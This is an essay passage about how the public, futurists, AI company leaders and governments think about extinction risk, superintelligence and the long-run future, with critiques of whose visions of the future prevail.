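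*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from the United States and China, conducted between 2022 and 2024, that examined what people would do about the risk. In each survey, 66% to 70% of respondents said extinction within a century would be bad, compared with 78% of Americans in the 2019 research. In one American survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

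The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The American figure is close to the experts' median in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But when the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants.

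People's stated priorities depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, participants ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But the rankings of extinction were more spread out than random placement would have produced, so many participants must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

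Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the stakes of extinction easier to see, and it lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it barely changed how they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care.

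In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most passed the practice questions. The training did not raise the priority they gave to extinction either, and it reduced their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

The researchers favour the explanation that these priorities are fairly fixed and do not come from such calculations. The experiments fit this explanation, but they would also fit a sense of duty to help people who are suffering now, which the researchers acknowledge they did not examine closely. On the same scale from −3 to +3, one experiment's control group averaged 0.54 in favour of reducing extinction risk, while the other's averaged 0.68 in favour of current issues. People's priorities can apparently shift with the sample or the preceding questions, even when an argument does little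 to change them.

### Speaking for people not yet born

*Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports experimental interventions that increased moral concern for future generations, even when participants had a limited amount of concern to share out. Having to share out limited concern is a harder test than being asked whether the future matters, but it still measures attitudes rather than sacrifices.

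The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues used a method called Future Design, which gives some participants the job of representing people who do not yet exist. In a laboratory game published in 2017, groups of three chose between two sums of money. Only the larger sum reduced what the next group could earn. When no member represented later groups, 28% of groups chose the smaller sum, compared with 60% when one member had that role.

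The researchers also tried the method in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, where residents discussed local policy up to 2060. Some groups took part as themselves, while others imagined they were living in 2060 and gave advice from that perspective. The two sides then negotiated a joint plan, and more than half of the measures they adopted came from the groups imagining 2060.

The laboratory result is partly built into the method, because a person whose job is to defend later groups will usually do so. The result is still useful because it shows that one such person in a group of three can change the group's decision when real money is at stake. The Yahaba study is closer to politics, but it covers one town and a small number of volunteers.

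Yahaba and the experiments on utopias are good evidence against the claim that people cannot think far ahead. Yahaba's residents worked out practical proposals for 45 years ahead, more than twice as far as the point at which respondents to the web survey could no longer imagine the future. The residents had time, a definite task and other people to work with, none of which a survey provides.

A town in 2060 is much easier to imagine than a civilisation in 2500. The imaginary residents could represent people much like themselves who need water pipes and schools. It would be far harder to speak for digital minds, or for citizens whose preferences a government had designed. Even for 2060, nobody can yet check whether the imaginary residents' preferences match those of the real ones.

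### What pollsters ask about superintelligence

Pollsters mostly ask people whether advanced AI worries them and what governments should do about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the technology, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute wanted such a result, and few people would object to the word "safe", but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

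A government can learn from this that the public wants caution, but not what people want the caution to achieve. Someone who would accept a proven, controllable superintelligence has not said who should control it, whether its owners should share the wealth, or whether any decision made with its help should be permanent.

Some pollsters ask about more than jobs, safety and regulation. In another 2025 survey, Pew found that half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to make them better. That question concerns how people will live, but it covers the effects of AI in general rather than a world with superintelligence.

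The closest evidence on how the public pictures the long run comes from a survey that the Sentience Institute, an American research group, ran in 2021 and 2023. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analyses the answers of 2,401 American adults who imagined a world with widespread sentient AI. Participants predicted whether people would exploit such systems for labour, treat them cruelly or experiment on them, and whether anyone would campaign for their rights. The average answers were mixed, and predictions varied with people's politics and with how readily they attributed a mind to AI.

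People's predictions don't necessarily show what they want, since someone who expects cruelty may be appalled by it. But the survey shows that pollsters can ask ordinary people about digital minds and get answers that vary in understandable ways. Pollsters could also ask whether a parliament should be able to pass a law that its successors can't repeal, or whether the first company to reach another star should own it.

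Pollsters sometimes ask the public about the long run, but they seldom ask who should hold power or which decisions should last. If they did, people's first answers would probably be unstable, as their answers about extinction were. A government that wanted to act on the public's answers would do better to give a few hundred randomly chosen citizens several days to hear opposing experts and debate a draft law than to add another question to a telephone poll.

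## The charge that expert thinking is shallow

Pollsters hardly ever ask ordinary people to describe a good world with superintelligence, so it is understandable that they haven't done so. People who write about AI for a living don't have that excuse, and critics complain that their thinking about the long run is shallow too. Used as an insult, "shallow" doesn't help anyone judge their work, but two writers in futures studies, the academic field that examines how people think about the future, have given it a more exact meaning.

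### Levels and layers

Slaughter (2004), in *Beyond the Mundane*, sorts futures work into three levels. "Pop" futurists focus on gadgets and obvious trends, and find hope in wealth, power and technical progress. Most professionals do "problem-oriented" work, in which they study a problem such as pollution and propose new laws or organisations, but take society's basic beliefs for granted. "Critical" futurists question those beliefs, such as the idea that growth is good, and ask whose interests they serve. Slaughter compares the levels by asking six questions of each, including what stays the same and what the most important problems are. Pop futurists seldom consider what stays the same. For example, they might predict a robot that cleans the house without asking whether families will still live together.

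One of Slaughter's examples of pop futurism is Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that computers would overtake human minds and eventually contain them. Slaughter was astounded that anyone could contemplate this without asking whether it was desirable, which is a fair complaint. But he also called the book's world a "late-industrial fantasy" and argued that a chess program only follows rules and doesn't understand meaning. AI systems may still not understand meaning, but they now write most of the code at a leading AI company. Kurzweil's simple extrapolation of computing power was a better guide to this than Slaughter's critique, so deeper thinking about the future isn't always more accurate.

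*Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) presents the second scheme, which has four layers. The top layer, the "litany", consists of headline claims and trends, often exaggerated. Below it are social causes, then the worldview that shapes how a problem looks, and finally the myths and metaphors that give the worldview its emotional force.

At a workshop in Thailand in 1993, participants applied the method to Bangkok's traffic. At the first layer, the problem was congestion and pollution, and the answer was to hire transport consultants. At the second, the problem was too few roads, and the answer was to build more. At the third, participants blamed a model of growth in which wealth was concentrated in the city and rural people were looked down on, so they proposed decentralising the economy. At the fourth, they wanted new stories about what it means to be Thai, in which local self-reliance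 would be valued.

Slaughter ranks his levels, but Inayatullah favours no layer and wants people to move up and down between them. By his standard, an essay that discusses only myths is as incomplete as one that lists only gadgets. Thinking about the future is shallow, in this sense, when it examines only the layers near the surface.

Inayatullah admits that his method doesn't forecast, and that a group can spend so long questioning a problem that it never designs a policy. The layers may not suit every culture either. *Myth in CLA* proposes replacing "myth" with two terms for Chinese users, "core belief" and "heroic myth". Inayatullah's least satisfying workshop was with the senior managers of an Australian university that was losing government funding. They could hardly step outside the administrative way of thinking their jobs depended on. Executives of an AI company might find it just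 as hard.

### One claim in four layers

Many people claim that AI will cure disease and end the need to work, so this is a good claim to try the method on. The table gives one way to fill in the layers.

| Layer | What it contains here | What someone might do |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | AI will cure disease and end the need to work | Build AI faster |
| Social causes | Trials, patents and clinics; wages, ownership and taxes | Reform drug approval or taxation |
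| Worldview | Illness is a technical fault, and work is only a cost | Ask what care and jobs provide besides cures and pay |
| Myth | Machines lead people back to paradise | Try another story and see what changes |

The second layer already undermines the headline. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year, largely because health services don't find and treat everyone who has it. Work raises a similar problem. In most rich countries, more than half of national income goes to workers. If machines did all the work, that money would go to the machines' owners unless governments redistributed it. A family that lives on a salary would be free from the need to work only if someone else supported it.

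At the third layer, the claim assumes that intelligence is something inside a machine, which can then solve society's problems from outside. By contrast, Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that regulates itself. Someone who agreed with him would be more interested in how AI could help clinics, families and governments work together than in a machine that replaced them.

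The fourth layer is the easiest to mock and the hardest to test. In Genesis, Adam has to work for his food after he leaves Eden, and the claim about AI implies a return to life without that work. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likens excitement about AGI to religious expectation of the end times. He is suspicious of it partly because definitions of AGI range from human-level ability to a new form of life. Someone who thinks of King Midas instead of Eden will want safeguards before speed, because Midas got exactly what he wished for and regretted it.

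The exercise doesn't help predict whether AI will cure anything, which depends on biology and clinical trials. Two analysts could also fill in the lower rows differently, and no experiment would show who was right. It is still useful because it leads quickly to the question of who will own the machines, which is easy to miss in the headline.

### Destinations without a route

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who take superintelligence seriously. In the essay that introduced viatopia, Forethought's MacAskill complains that almost no one has set out a positive vision of what should follow superintelligence, and that few people even ask, "What if we succeed?" Company leaders mostly promise specific benefits such as cures, better mental health, prosperity and excellent education. He thinks this falls far short of a vision, because AGI won't leave the world "just like ours except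 we're richer and have better health".

"Almost no one" is an exaggeration if it refers to the number of proposals. MacAskill lists exceptions himself, including Bostrom and Drexler, and *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds enough material for five clusters. But most of this material is in long books, on the websites of small research groups or on discussion forums, where few ministers or voters will see it. If that is the main problem, a clear summary for legislators would help more than another vision.

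The complaint about quality is harder to answer. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, positive visions tend to lack a theory of transition. They describe where civilisation ends up but skip the dangerous period in which companies are automating AI research, tools for cooperation are unfinished and nobody has secured power. *AI 2040* is a partial exception, since its plot spends a decade on the transition. *Building Political Superintelligence* finds a similar gap in politics. None of the politicians who attack AI, the protesters who want a pause or the accelerationists offer a positive vision of how AI could strengthen democracy.

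Another complaint is that advocates imagine radical AI but overlook how it would change the rest of the world. Some animal advocates expect AI to make cultivated meat cheap, but plan to face the same farm lobby and regulators as today. Some investors expect machines to do all the work, but assume their shares will still entitle them to the profits.

Expecting institutions to survive great changes in technology isn't always wrong. American property law survived the arrival of railways, electricity and computers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread over decades, an advocate can reasonably expect familiar regulators for most of her career. But she would be wrong to use one timetable for the technology and another for the politics. If she expects superintelligence in five years and her campaign needs twenty, she should explain what purpose the new law would serve by the time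 it passes.

### What company leaders have written

The best way to test these complaints is to read what the people building AI have published. The table covers two essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

| Essay | Power | Ownership | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Democracies should gain a clear lead in AI | Perhaps a large universal basic income, perhaps something stranger | Fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to win in the end |
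| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Governments or AI companies could use AI to seize power | Extreme fortunes are a danger, and taxes should rise | Developers should train AI on a written constitution |
| Altman, *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) | Power will shift from workers to owners | Every adult should own a share of companies and land | Not a main subject |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | No person, company or country should have too much | Superintelligence should be cheap and widely available | Society should set broad limits |

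*Machines of Loving Grace* is the most detailed account of the benefits, and much of it goes beyond a list of headlines. Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and explains which steps, such as clinical trials, would still take time. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. This plan is a theory of transition, though it depends on the leading countries not abusing their lead.

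He is much vaguer about how people would live without jobs. He suggests, among other things, that AI systems might run the economy and distribute resources according to some judgement derived from human values. He doesn't work out whose values these would be or how anyone could appeal the decisions.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei is more direct about his own industry, naming AI companies among those that might seize power. He also mentions that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is generous, but it would leave a few founders deciding who benefits.

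Altman's 2021 essay contains the most concrete plan for ownership. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and privately owned land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years. A yearly tax of 2.5% on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He lowered this to about $13,500 because the tax would reduce the value of the companies and land. Companies would pay in shares, so citizens would gradually become part-owners. The plan is far from shallow on this question, but it covers only the United States, so a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's AI would get nothing.

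By 2025 Altman was less specific. In *The Gentle Singularity* he proposes solving alignment first and then spreading superintelligence widely, but he gives no mechanism for stopping a leading company from refusing to share it.

The moral status of AI systems is not a main subject of any of the four essays. Amodei's first essay has sections on health, the mind, poverty, governance and work, and his second deals with five kinds of risk, none of which is harm to the systems themselves. Companies do give the question some attention elsewhere. For example, the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats their moral status as deeply uncertain. But someone who read only the leaders' essays would hardly learn that a decision about digital minds might be coming.

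### Why official reports stop in 2030

Governments have written a good deal about AI, but rarely about anything after 2030. The British and OECD scenarios extend to 2030, as does the discussion of future capabilities in the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of about thirty governments.

The British scenarios vary who controls AI, so they cover power to some extent. But neither they nor the OECD scenarios vary what people come to value or whether AI systems have interests of their own.

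An official planning next year's budget has good reason to stop at 2030, but public bodies look further ahead on other subjects. American regulators could set radiation limits covering a million years for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain because radioactive decay is so predictable. Climate research is a closer comparison. The scenarios the UN's climate panel uses run to 2100 and include different assumptions about population, inequality and cooperation between countries, which nobody can predict well either. Researchers state their assumptions and work out what would follow, and a government could commission the same kind of work on the ownership of AI.

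### Good reasons to say little

Futurists have a poor record of predicting the social effects of technology, so a writer who declines to describe society in 2100 may be honest about the limits of their knowledge. Such restraint is especially welcome from company leaders like Altman and Amodei, because nobody elected them, and a detailed plan from either for what humanity should value would be more alarming than a vague one.

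But their restraint is selective. Amodei forecasts a century of progress in biology, then becomes tentative about income and ownership. That poor record justifies some of the difference, but it doesn't excuse silence about a company's own conduct. A chief executive can say which decisions the company will refuse to make alone, or who could overrule it, without forecasting anything.

Near-term work may also do more for the distant future than writing about it does. A lawyer who secures outside inspectors the right to examine AI companies could help prevent a seizure of power, whatever society looks like in 2500. But she still needs some idea of what she is protecting. If a proposed merger of AI projects would improve safety but concentrate power, she can't judge it by looking only at the next two years.

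### Whom the forecasts serve

Political critics object more to whose visions of the future get funded than to a lack of imagination. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025) that forecasts of superintelligence are a strategy for gaining power. On this account, leaders who warn of extinction while racing to build the technology make themselves seem indispensable, attract vast investment and treat democratic control as a luxury.

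His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. The episode shows that investors and staff had more power than the board meant to oversee the company. It is much weaker evidence about whether the forecasts are true, since people can profit from a claim that is correct.

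Self-interest does make a claim weaker evidence. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A listener who thought it 50% likely that superintelligence was near should raise her estimate only to about 54% after hearing the announcement. She should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as independent tests of AI systems. She should also give more weight to people who give something up to issue warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

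O'Sullivan also argues that experts have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that the predicted date keeps getting later. This is a good reason to distrust a confident date. But in the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' estimates moved much closer within a year, so the date is no longer simply getting later. His argument about the arms race is stronger. He writes that companies justify speed by pointing to less careful rivals, and Amodei used a version of that argument when he rejected a pause. But Amodei also proposed compulsory waiting periods that would slow his own company, which fits O'Sullivan's account less well.

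Academics may be under similar pressure. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes two editors of a journal issue on AI who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at research centres on existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines three beliefs: that people should explore radically enhanced forms of life, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future often matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists of any kind, and in another, 90% of respondents from a transhumanist association were men.

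These beliefs affect the field's central definition. In Bostrom's original scheme, a permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology therefore counts as one, as does extinction in a nuclear war. Suppose governments permanently banned a line of research that might kill everyone, but that civilisation needs in order to reach maturity. Under a strict reading of the definition, the ban would be a catastrophe, even though people who want humanity to survive would call it a success.

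Alternatives get little attention. In May 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's two main papers on the subject and 24 of a rival framework from 2018, which had been available for much less time. Funding also comes from few sources. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given about $196 million in grants on the risks of AI, not all of them existential. In a forum post that shares the title of their paper, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp described losing friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over matters including whether to publish the paper and whether funders would turn against them. This is one side's account, and the paper did come out. In the 2024 version, they add that the dominant approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risk.

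A small group doesn't have to be representative of the public to study a neglected danger, just as volcanologists don't. Counting only the preferences of people now alive would also leave out everyone born later. The criticism is strongest when the group advises governments on what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp sensibly propose separating the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which society is best, and giving the public more say in that question.

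The harshest version of the political critique concerns the origins of these ideas. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven related ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism. They argue that the movement to build AGI retains discriminatory attitudes, harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while claiming to benefit humanity.

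Where an idea came from can't alone settle whether the criticism is right. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics", but he also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which his critics also use. Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that eugenic attitudes still affect what engineers build. The habit of ranking all minds on one scale of intelligence is a plausible example.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It may be, but only for some questions. Torres observes that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible, have almost identical visions of the distant future. Someone asking what those visions of the year 2500 leave out could reasonably treat the two groups together. But a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI this year would need to distinguish them, because many effective altruists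 would support restrictions and the accelerationists would oppose them.

### Harm that is already happening

Some critics object to speculation about superintelligence mainly because it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Sullivan's examples include warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm, and people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse all day to train AI filters. He argues that governments concentrate on hypothetical future systems while labour law falls behind.

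The claim about public attention is the easiest to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between the two worries. But the experiments didn't test whether the two concerns compete for scarcer resources, such as research grants, careers and parliamentary committees' time.

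O'Sullivan's evidence about law is mixed. He cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, but President Trump had revoked it almost eleven months before the essay appeared. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, though he acknowledges that it tries to regulate present harms. Much of the Act concerns existing uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring.

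Limited money and staff are a more serious difficulty. A regulator with fifty inspectors must choose how to divide them between warehouses and AI laboratories, and someone will lose out whatever it chooses. Supporters of long-run work reply that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve some of the inspectors. That is a reason to send some to the laboratories, but it doesn't justify neglecting the warehouses.

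Sometimes the same measure serves both purposes. O'Sullivan objects to police using facial recognition to identify protesters. A ruler who wanted to stay in power for centuries would also need such a system, and extending an existing one would be much easier than building one from nothing.
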